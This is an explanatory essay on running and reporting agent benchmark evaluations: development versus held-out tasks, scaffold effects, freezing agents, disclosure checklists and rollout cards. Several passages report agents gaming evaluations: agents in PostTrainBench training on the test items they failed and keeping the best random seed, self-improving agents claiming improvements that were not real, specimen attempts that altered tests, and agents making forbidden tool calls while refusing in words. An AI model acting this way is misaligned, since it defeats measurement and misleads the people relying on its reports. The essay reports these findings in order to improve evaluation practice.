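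In 2019 Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting in large machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit repeatedly against the same test data. Much of the reason is probably that the test sets were large. With 10,000 test examples and an accuracy of 50%, the standard deviation is 0.5 points, so the best score among 1,000 equally good entries would be only about 1.6 points too high. With 100 tasks, it would be about 16 points too high. Agent developers can also read how every attempt failed, which tells them far more than a total score.

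So the evidence from competitions doesn't apply to a benchmark of a few dozen tasks. Kapoor and colleagues criticised agent benchmarks in 2024 because many lacked an adequate set of held-out tasks, and users therefore couldn't tell general ability from adaptation to the benchmark.

### Changing the agent and correcting the test

Debugging often reveals faults in the benchmark too. Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95% through both a change of agent and corrections to the test. The benchmark's developers published an intermediate score that separates the two effects.

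According to Kapoor's *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025), the 42% came from CORE-Agent, the leaderboard's standard scaffold. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, and it scored 78%. The leaderboard's team then checked the rejected answers by hand, accepted those for eight tasks, and removed one task because its dataset was no longer online. These changes raised the score to 95%.

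The first 36 points therefore came from changing the agent, and the other 17 from correcting the test. The 36 points are a real difference between two agents on these tasks, too large to attribute easily to luck. They don't show that the original 42% was wrong, because CORE-Agent with Opus 4.5 did get that score under the old grader. The 17 points aren't evidence about either scaffold. They apply only to the agent whose answers the team checked, so the 95% isn't comparable with other agents' automatic scores.

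Anthropic describes the new scaffold as less constrained, which makes it sound like the removal of an obstacle. But the same change helped some models and hurt another:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Results elsewhere are also mixed. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither Claude Code nor Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, seemed to beat METR's own scaffolds in tests with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. An evaluator who switches scaffold after a poor result is therefore choosing between agents, and has to allow the same choice of scaffold for the other models.

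Nadgir and colleagues later tested Opus 4.5 on a corrected benchmark, CORE-Bench v1.1. It scored 89.7% in Claude Code and 82.1% in CORE-Agent, a gap of three tasks out of 39. This comparison doesn't isolate the scaffold either. The model had a reasoning budget only in Claude Code, and CORE-Agent allowed five hours per task instead of 45 minutes. The tasks had also changed, so nobody can say why the gap shrank from 36 points to 8. Even so, quoting 36 points as the general benefit of a better scaffold would be unwise.

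### Looking for bugs only when a score disappoints

Correcting a faulty test is legitimate, but the corrections will be biased if the evaluator checks only the failures. Suppose a grader gives the wrong verdict on a tenth of correct solutions and a tenth of incorrect ones. An agent that solves 60 of 100 tasks then passes 58: 54 that it solved and 4 that it didn't. An evaluator who is disappointed by 58% and checks only the 42 failures will find 6 correct solutions and raise the score to 64%. Checking the passes as well would remove the 4 incorrect solutions and give the correct score of 60%.

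The bias is larger when two agents are compared. If a second agent also solves 60 tasks but nobody is disappointed by its score of 58%, that score is left unchanged, and the first agent appears to lead by 6 points.

A broader audit of CORE-Bench found faults that raised scores as well as faults that lowered them. Nadgir and colleagues used language models to flag suspicious steps in the logs of top agents, whether the agent had passed or failed. They then read the flagged logs and all the failures by hand. Of the 45 original tasks, 15 contained errors, such as a wrong reference answer or a grader that rejected correct rounding. Twenty tasks, including four of those 15, had shortcuts. For example, one question asked for the label of a blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess from the plotting software's default order of colours. Checking only failures would have missed shortcuts that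 let agents pass.

After 16 tasks were removed, 15 edited and ten added, the best agent scored 100% and the next four scored 97.4%, so top agents' high scores on CORE-Bench weren't simply the result of shortcuts.

Nadgir and colleagues also tested whether these abilities carry over to other fields, using 19 tasks mostly from physics, engineering and economics. Twelve agents scored between 84.2% and 100%, which suggests that adaptation to the original tasks explains little of their success. But in the last stage of preparing the new tasks, they reviewed only the incorrect answers from 12 runs, apparently by the same agents, and then removed five of 24 tasks and regraded one. In the extreme case, an agent that failed all five and passed 17 of the other 19 would have risen from 71% to 89%. The five tasks may well have been faulty, but checking only failures was much more likely to raise the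 scores than to lower them.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka avoided this problem when checking for violations of the data rules. They checked every delivered program and published each verdict with its reason. They cleared seven flagged programs, including a borderline one that ranked 38th among the 50 rule-abiding programs from its agent and model. They audited weak results as carefully as strong ones, so a program's score didn't determine whether they looked for violations in it.

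### The freezing procedure

An evaluator can keep development separate from measurement in five steps:

1. Divide the tasks at random into development tasks and held-out tasks, before anyone works on the agent.
2. Debug on the development tasks only.
3. Freeze the agent and the rules of the evaluation, and record the date.
4. Make the planned number of runs on the held-out tasks.
5. Report all of them.

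Closely related tasks belong in the same part. If two tasks come from the same software project, a note in the prompt about how that project runs its tests will help with both. Putting one in each part would let some adaptation to the project count as general ability. Drawing whole projects at random is therefore better than drawing single tasks.

The evaluator still has to check that the held-out tasks work. Running the reference solutions and an agent that does nothing will reveal many faults without showing how the real agent performs. Anthropic doesn't take a score at face value until somebody has read some of the transcripts. This is good advice, but it conflicts with keeping the tasks hidden. As a compromise, someone outside the development team can read the transcripts after the evaluation runs and tell the developers about faults in the test but not about weaknesses in the agent.

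The freeze has to cover everything that could change the score:

- the scaffold's code, with the exact version of any product it uses
- all prompts and tools
- the model's exact version and settings
- the limits on calls, tokens, time and memory
- the rules for restarts, exclusions and broken rules
- the task list, the grader and the number of runs

The scaffold's version is easy to overlook because products such as Codex update often. Nadgir and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 in two versions of Codex and found accuracy about 40% higher with version 0.122 than with version 0.130.0. With the newer version, the agent ran about two-thirds as many commands and wrote a quarter as many output tokens. An automatic update between two runs could therefore change the results more than months of work on the agent.

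Sometimes an exception to the freeze is unavoidable. *Permission Denied* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents in restricted environments, froze Claude Code at version 2.1.206, which couldn't communicate with Claude Opus 5, a model released after the runs had finished. The paper tested Opus 5 with version 2.1.220, kept every other Claude model on the old version, excluded the failed requests and recorded the exception. This was reasonable because the requests failed before the agent received any usable response, so the reason for changing versions had nothing to do with how well the model performed.

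The exception Nadgir and colleagues made for GPT-5.1 in their consistency tests is harder to defend. They ran four models in the newer version of Codex but ran GPT-5.1 in the older one, where it was known to score higher. They say so in the paper, and the newer version may simply have worked badly with an older model. But they didn't choose between the two versions for each of the other four models.

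Recording the date proves little if the developers can edit the record later. To prevent this, they can commit the frozen files to a public repository, or publish a hash of the files if they want to keep them private. The record also needs to include the number of planned runs. If five runs are planned and the third scores 4 points below the others, it still counts towards the average.

Held-out tasks gradually lose their value if the team changes the agent after a poor result and measures it again on the same tasks, because the new version depends on the earlier result. A few such rounds may do little harm with 500 tasks if the developers see only total scores. Once they have read the failed transcripts, those tasks become development tasks, and the next evaluation needs new ones.

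### When a bug appears after the evaluation

Suppose a developer discovers after the final run that the agent's search tool ignores file names with spaces. The result is still valid for the frozen version, because the bug is part of that version and anyone using it would have had the same problem. The team can fix the tool, but the fixed agent is a new version that needs to be frozen and evaluated separately. If the developer found the bug by reading attempts on the held-out tasks, the new version also needs to be evaluated on different tasks.

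A bug in the tasks, grader or environment is different because it affects every agent. The evaluator has to fix it for all of them, rerun everything and keep the old results visible under the old version number. If the bug was only in the grader, the evaluator can re-grade the existing attempts instead of rerunning them, but has to include the attempts that passed.

Correcting the score of just one agent would be unfair even if the same bug affected all of them. METR found tasks that asked agents to reach a stated score, while the grader required them to exceed it. Anthropic reports that this penalised models such as Claude that followed the instruction, while models that ignored it got better results. Repairing the grader therefore helps some models much more than others, and all of them have to be regraded or rerun to measure the difference.

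When a benchmark is corrected, old agents also need new scores. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), an update of a 2024 benchmark of office tasks, tested GPT-4 on both versions. GPT-4 scored 49% on the old version and 57% on the corrected one, although the wording or reference answer had changed in only 8% of tasks, or about 14% of tasks when grading changes and corrected data are included. Without this test, a reader comparing a 2024 score with a 2026 score would have mistaken the 8 points gained from the corrections for progress in AI.

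When rerunning everything is too expensive or some older models are no longer available, the evaluator can label each score with its benchmark version and compare agents only within a version. *BC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, does this. It reports that Claude Opus 4.6 beat Claude Opus 4.5 by 5.3 points on the same version, but warns against treating its full table as a definitive ranking because the scores come from different versions.

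The CORE-Bench leaderboard also kept Opus 4.5's old automatic score of 77.78% on its *Claude Code* page, next to the automatic scores of three other models. A note on the *CORE-Bench Hard* page explains that the model did much better after manual scoring. Readers can therefore compare the four models under the same grader and learn that the grader was too strict.

### Benchmarks too small to split

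Dividing a small benchmark leaves too few tasks for either debugging or measurement. Half of CORE-Bench v1.1 would be about 20 tasks, so each would be worth 5 points, and the score of an agent with a 50% chance of solving each task would have a standard deviation of 11 points between runs. Averaging repeated runs would reduce that spread, but results on 20 tasks would still be weak evidence of how the agent would do on others.

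The simplest solution is to develop on other tasks and save the whole benchmark for measurement. According to Anthropic, 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures are a great start for early development, when changes tend to have large effects. A team can write its development tasks itself or take them from another benchmark. If it has already debugged on the small benchmark, it can write new tasks after the freeze. CORE-Bench's developers prepared for this by keeping a private test set based on different papers and planning to use it once an agent passed 80%.

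If a program does the development, the evaluator can use every task for both development and testing through *cross-validation*. With 40 tasks in five groups of eight, the program improves the agent using four groups and then tests it on the fifth. It does this five times, starting from the original agent each time, so that each group serves once as the test. The average score measures the development method rather than any one of the five agents. Cawley and Talbot recommend judging an algorithm together with its tuning procedure for much the same reason. Cross-validation requires five developments instead of one, and it doesn't work well with human developers, who remember what they learned from the first four groups.

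If none of this is possible, the team can still publish the score as a development result and state how many variants it tried. Readers then know that the score is probably too high, though not by how much.

### Agents that do their own development

Agents now run experiments to improve programs, models and other agents, but they often judge their own results poorly. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied the records of 119 existing runs. Two of the three benchmarks they used logged the actual result of each experiment, so the researchers could check the agents' conclusions. In the nanoGPT speedrun, agents try to train a small language model faster, and in Chip-Bench, they optimise computer chip designs. The table shows how often an experiment really beat the best result so far in its run.

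| Agent's conclusion | Speedrun | Chip-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 16% | 29% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% |
| None stated | 3% | 31% |

On the speedrun, the agents' conclusions were somewhat informative, but most of the improvements they claimed weren't real. On Chip-Bench, experiments that agents called improvements did no better than those they didn't comment on. The test is strict, because it counts a claimed improvement as false if the change beat the previous version but not the run's best. The speedrun figures also come from only eight runs, and a language model extracted the agents' conclusions from the logs. These limitations make the exact percentages uncertain, but they probably don't explain such a large gap between claims and results.

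Noise explains much of the problem on the speedrun, where rerunning the same configuration changed the result more than most configuration changes did. Of the agents' 324 follow-up experiments, 194 built on a supposed improvement that wasn't real. This is the same problem as in the 20-variant example, except that the developer is an agent and can try far more variants.

Some agents also tuned directly on test items. In PostTrainBench, an agent has ten hours to train a small model for a given test. Shi and colleagues found that GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 repeatedly tested the model they were training, read which items it had failed and wrote training examples to cover those items. This accounted for 22 of the two models' 24 recorded rule violations. In three of the four violations by GPT models, the agent repeated one training recipe with different random seeds and kept the best result.

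An evaluator can prevent the first kind of violation by storing the held-out tasks where the agent can't reach them. False improvements need a different safeguard, because they also occur on development tasks. If an agent runs a program once before a change and once after it, a useless change will look like an improvement about half the time. The harness could instead require the new version to score higher than the old one in three comparisons out of three, each with fresh runs of both versions. Only about one useless change in eight would then pass, but each change would take up to six runs to test, and the harness would reject some small but real improvements.

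## What a report of an agent evaluation should state

Readers depend on evaluators to describe how they got a score, because they can't tell from the number alone whether it came from a frozen agent on held-out tasks or was the best of twenty development runs. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, recall trying to choose between two published SWE-bench Verified scores that were about ten points apart for nominally the same model. After an afternoon with both publications and the benchmark's code, they knew that one team had used the official scaffold and the other its own, but they still didn't know which score to cite. They also couldn't easily find out which version of the official scaffold the first team had used, because the scaffold's maintainers had since moved the version label.

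### The entries a reader needs

A complete report contains:

- the exact versions of the model, scaffold, prompts, tools, tasks, grader and container images, with the dates of the runs
- the number of development runs, the number of variants tried, and the tasks they used
- the method of restoring the initial state, and how the evaluators checked it
- every limit, and what the harness did when an attempt reached it
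- the number of evaluation runs planned and the number made
- counts of crashed, restarted, excluded and rule-breaking attempts
- the mean of all evaluation runs, with its spread
- the rule that turned attempts into a score
- the cost, including the attempts that failed
- any later change to the published figures

Some version names aren't exact enough. Maintainers can later attach a Docker tag such as "latest" to a different image. A *digest* is a hash of the image, so it always refers to the same one. For models on a provider's servers, Moghadasi and Ghaderi ask for the date of the run, which a reader can compare with the provider's announcements of changes.

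A report should state how many runs were planned before the first one, even if it also states how many were made. Without that plan, readers can't rule out that five published runs were the best five of twelve.

### A specimen report

Everything in this example is invented: the agent Fixer, its rival Patcher, the benchmark RepairBench and all the figures.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Fixer 1.4.2 with the model M-3 (version of 4 August 2026), temperature 0.7; prompts and tools in the published code |
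| Benchmark | RepairBench 2.1, 250 bugs from 250 software projects; grader version 2.1.3, which runs hidden tests |
| Division of tasks | 50 development tasks and 200 held-out tasks, drawn at random before work on the agent began |
| Development | 34 runs of 21 variants on the development tasks, none on the held-out tasks; highest score 70%, frozen version 66% |
| Freeze | 1 September 2026; the team published a hash of the agent, rules and plan that day |
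| Reset | New container for every attempt, from images with listed digests; project history cut to one commit; no internet access |
| Reset check | Fingerprints matched the reference at all 1,024 starts; an agent that does nothing scored 0% |
| Token limit | 2 million per attempt, including cached and reasoning tokens; the harness then grades the files as they stand |
| Time limit | 2 hours, excluding waits for the provider; same treatment |
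| Memory | 4 GB guaranteed; the system kills the container above 12 GB, and the attempt fails |
| Notice to the agent | Token and time limits, stated once at the start |
| Evaluation runs | 5 planned, 5 made, from 7 to 11 September 2026; 1,000 attempts |
| Infrastructure failures | 24 attempts, each restarted once under a rule fixed beforehand; 9 then passed, 13 failed, and 2 crashed again and count as failures |
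| Attempts at the token limit | 61, of which 12 passed |
| Broken rules | A script checked every attempt; 4 had altered the tests and count as failures |
| Excluded tasks | None |
| Main score | pass@1 of 58.0% (580 of 1,000 attempts); the runs scored 58.0, 60.5, 55.5, 59.0 and 57.0% |
| Spread | Run-to-run standard deviation of 2.1 points, estimated from individual tasks |
| 95% interval | 56.1 to 59.9% for these 200 tasks; 52 to 64% for new tasks of the same kind |
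| Other measures | pass@5 of 78.0%, pass^5 of 40.0% |
| Cost | $1.90 per attempt; $1,900 for the evaluation runs and about $3,200 for development |
| Comparison | Patcher's developer reports 64% from one run on all 250 tasks, with 1 million tokens per attempt |
| Records | Result of every attempt public; transcripts available to approved researchers |
| Changes since publication | None |

Readers can use the counts to apply a different rule from the team's. Of the 976 attempts that didn't crash, 571 passed. The score would be 57.1% if the team counted all 24 crashes as failures and 58.5% if it dropped them, so the treatment of crashes hardly matters here.

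### A misleading headline from the same data

Suppose Fixer's developers announce that "Fixer solves 78% of RepairBench for $1.90 a task, beating Patcher's 64%." The announcement is badly misleading, even though all three numbers appear in the specimen.

The most important missing entry is the scoring rule. The 78% is pass@5, meaning Fixer solved 156 of the 200 tasks in at least one of five attempts. A customer who runs Fixer once on each bug can expect it to fix about 58% of them. The $1.90 price covers one attempt, but the 78% took five attempts per task, which cost $9.50.

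If the report omits the conditions of Patcher's test, readers will also assume that both agents took the same test. Patcher had a single attempt at each task. When Fixer is scored on a single attempt too, it is 6 points behind Patcher instead of 14 ahead. This still doesn't show that Patcher is better, because Patcher ran once, had half as many tokens, and attempted 50 tasks that Fixer's score leaves out.

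The line could be nearly as short without misleading anyone: "Fixer solves 58% of held-out RepairBench tasks in one attempt, averaged over all five planned runs."

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A real comparison of this kind circulated in September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the agent must work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested the model in two harnesses and reported the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the Standard harness, every provider's model gets the same minimal interface and chooses which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

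ARC Prize published a score and a cost for six levels of reasoning effort in each harness. The table shows three of them.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

Astra's 99.9% was widely compared with the 7.8% scored by an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 99.9% came from the Provider Adapter and the 7.8% from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement over 7.8%.

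The 99.9% is also the highest of six scores in its harness. Astra got 98.6% at maximum effort, and with only one score per setting, a reader can't tell whether the difference is more than chance. Because ARC Prize published the whole table, readers can see that the choice of row matters little in the Provider Adapter but a lot in the Standard harness.

Either harness can be a fair choice. OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reached 38.3% with retained reasoning and condensed conversations. That is nearly five times 7.8%, but OpenAI's title describes a tripling, so the two figures probably come from different task sets or settings. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that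 harnesses made for the benchmark are not allowed. He accepts general features open to all of a provider's customers "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". The notes on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now describe both harnesses.

OpenAI's launch post also shows why a report needs an entry for later changes. Forlini (2026) found in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that some figures had moved in Astra's favour. According to TNW's account of her findings, Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, doubled to 11.5%, a result from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell. Some edits helped Anthropic's models. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies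 should state what changed when they revise a published figure. If the post had included a dated line for each correction, Forlini would not have needed to compare archived copies.

### Planned, exploratory and retrospective results

An evaluator who looks at a large set of results will find patterns that nobody predicted, and some of them will be luck. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka therefore label each result of their flight-delay study by how it arose. Some of the labels are:

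| Result | Label |
|---|---|
| How much attempts vary within a pairing of scaffold and model, compared with the gaps between pairings | Planned |
| The larger model's advantage | Planned |
| One scaffold gains more than the others from the larger model | Exploratory |
| The benefit of keeping the best of several attempts | Retrospective |
| Smaller gains on flights from 2007 | Added afterwards, on unused data |

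In an exploratory comparison, the scaffold pi gained 0.0152 from the larger model, more than twice as much as either of the other two scaffolds, and a statistical test of whether the three gains differ gives p = 0.002. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka chose this comparison after seeing the data, so the p-value is much weaker evidence than it would be for a comparison chosen in advance. They show the differences between all three pairs of scaffolds and describe the pattern as something to test. On the 2007 flights, the pattern was in the same direction but no longer statistically clear.

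They also give their main figures under four ways of excluding attempts that broke the data rules. A reader who disagrees with the exclusions can see that these hardly change the gaps between the pairings' averages but do change the best score.

### Rollout cards

A written report contains the counts that its authors thought of. A *rollout card*, the format that Masters and colleagues propose, also preserves the attempts behind the counts (a rollout is an attempt). It has three main parts:

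- The *stored record* holds the task, the environment, the agent's messages and tool calls, the results, the files it produced, the timing and the final status of every attempt. A crash goes into the record as a change of status, so it can't vanish from the log.
- The *reporting rule* is the named procedure that turns the record into a score, with its code or version where available.
- The *drops manifest* is a list of what the score left out, such as excluded attempts and unused fields.

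A card for the Fixer evaluation would hold the 1,000 final attempts and the 24 abandoned attempts that crashed and were restarted. One reporting rule would average all 1,000 results, giving 58%. Another would count a task as solved if any of its five final attempts passed, giving 78%. Neither rule uses the abandoned attempts, the transcripts or the token counts, so the drops manifest for both would list them. A reader who saw only the 78% could then look up its rule and calculate the 58% from the same record.

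Other researchers can also use the record to answer questions the original team never asked. GAP is a benchmark that tests whether agents refuse harmful requests, and its released data include labels for both the written reply and the tool calls. Without running any new attempts, Masters and colleagues found that the agent had made a forbidden tool call in 1,002 (20.6%) of the 4,855 attempts with a safe reply. In nearly all of those 1,002 attempts, the agent had refused in words.

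Masters and colleagues picked GAP and three similar cases from a wider search because the data were detailed enough, and they report that most public releases keep only final outputs. The cases therefore show what a good record makes possible, but not how often reanalysis would find something important. Cards also don't prevent selective reporting, as they acknowledge. For example, a team that made twelve runs could publish a flawless card for only the best five.

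### What benchmark papers disclose

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, from which the items on clean and frozen environments came, has thirteen more items on reporting. Zhu, Jin and colleagues group them as follows:

| Items | What benchmark developers should provide |
|---|---|
| R.1–R.2 | Public data and a public evaluation harness |
| R.3–R.4 | Measures against contamination (models having seen the tasks in training) |
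| R.5–R.6 | A clear statement of what the benchmark measures and why its tasks measure it |
| R.7–R.9 | Efforts to fix known flaws, and the remaining flaws' effect in words and numbers |
| R.10–R.11 | Statistical significance and guidance on interpreting results |
| R.12–R.13 | Baselines for comparison |

All ten popular benchmarks that Zhu, Jin and colleagues assessed missed at least one of the thirteen reporting items, which by itself means little. It is more worrying that the developers of 80% of them didn't acknowledge weaknesses in design or implementation. Such weaknesses can affect scores considerably. In OSWorld's Chrome section, website changes had broken 13 of 46 tasks, which lowered one leading agent's score there by 28 points. Under item R.9, developers should publish figures like this one.

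The checklist is for people who build benchmarks, so it complements the list for people who run agents on them. None of its thirteen items requires reporting the number of development runs, planned runs or restarts, so a company could publish the best of its ten runs on a benchmark that satisfies them all.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi looked more closely at how papers describe the runs themselves. In May 2026 they reported an audit of twelve well-known benchmark papers and their code repositories, eight of them about agents. For each paper, the auditor gave 0, 0.5 or 1 in five fields. The agent papers averaged 0.38 overall:

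| Field | Average for the eight agent papers |
|---|---|
| Benchmark version, subset and grader | 0.56 |
| Scaffold, tools, limits and environment | 0.44 |
| Model settings | 0.56 |
| Counts of each kind of failure | 0.31 |
| Cost | 0.00 |

None of the eight gave the cost of running the models in tokens, time or money, and none identified its environment by a digest.

One person scored each paper once, and the scoring wasn't fully consistent. AgentBench got full marks for model settings and SWE-bench got half, although neither paper named the software that ran its open models. Giving SWE-bench full marks would raise the average only to 0.39, so the inconsistency doesn't seriously affect the result. A bigger limitation is that the audit covered papers that introduced benchmarks. SWE-bench's paper, for example, tested models without an agent scaffold and got 0 for the scaffold field. Later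 reports of scores on the same benchmarks may well disclose more.

The auditor found omissions but no false statements. Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that the harness should record the information automatically, and they supply patches of about 30 lines for two existing harnesses that do this. This would work well for versions, settings and token counts, but their template has no field for development runs or restarts, and a harness can't identify a development run unless somebody labels it.

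The same fix could supply the counts of failed attempts missing from the 50 repositories that Masters and colleagues audited. The software already detects when an attempt crashes, so it only has to print the total next to the score.

### Objections to disclosure

Transcripts can leak answers and private data. The transcript of a successful attempt contains a worked solution to the task. If a team publishes such transcripts, future models may train on them and later agents may find them online, and the tasks would then no longer work as held-out tests for anyone. Transcripts from a company's own software can also contain passwords or customers' names.

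Evaluators can withhold part of the record and still publish more than a score. Rollout cards allow five levels of release: the full record, a redacted one, a gated one for approved readers, data derived from the record, or a description alone. The card lists what is missing and why. For Fixer, a table of 200 numbered tasks, with the pass or fail result of five attempts at each, would let readers recalculate pass@1, pass@5, pass^5 and the spread without revealing anything about the bugs. To check the grader or look for cheating, an outside auditor would also need the gated transcripts.

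**Keeping records can cost less than repeating runs.** Text is cheap to store. At about four bytes per token, 1,000 transcripts of 100,000 tokens each take up about 400 MB before compression. Saved copies of whole virtual machines need far more space, but the evaluator can often keep just the files that the agent changed. If the record is thrown away, a later group has to pay for new attempts. Masters and colleagues cite estimates that the total cost of evaluating the most advanced models has risen between 3 and 18 times per year.

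A group that can make only one run can still report that it planned one run and made one, along with the likely spread in scores between runs from earlier work on the same benchmark.

**Nobody can easily check the number of development runs.** Fixer's developers report 34, but they could have made 200, or tried some variants on the held-out tasks. Readers couldn't detect this from the published record, because a team that hides runs would leave them out of it. This is the hardest objection to answer, and no available reply fully answers it.

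Registering an evaluation plan before the runs helps as long as an independent registry holds the frozen files and shows every plan the team deposits. Otherwise the team could register ten plans and report only the one that went well. Registration doesn't reveal development work that the team keeps secret, but an auditor with access to the team's bills from the model provider could check whether the claimed number of runs is plausible.

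If a third party runs the agent on private tasks, it hardly matters whether the developers made 34 or 200 runs on other tasks. The third party can also count how often a company submits a new version. The tasks could still be exposed, since a hosted model receives them on its provider's servers during the test.

Such runs can be expensive. The twelve GPT-6 Astra results in ARC Prize's table cost about $359,000 in total. An outside evaluator's setup may also put an agent at a disadvantage, as OpenAI argued about GPT-5.6 Sol. The developer can then publish its own result beside the independent one, with the harness, settings and cost of each.
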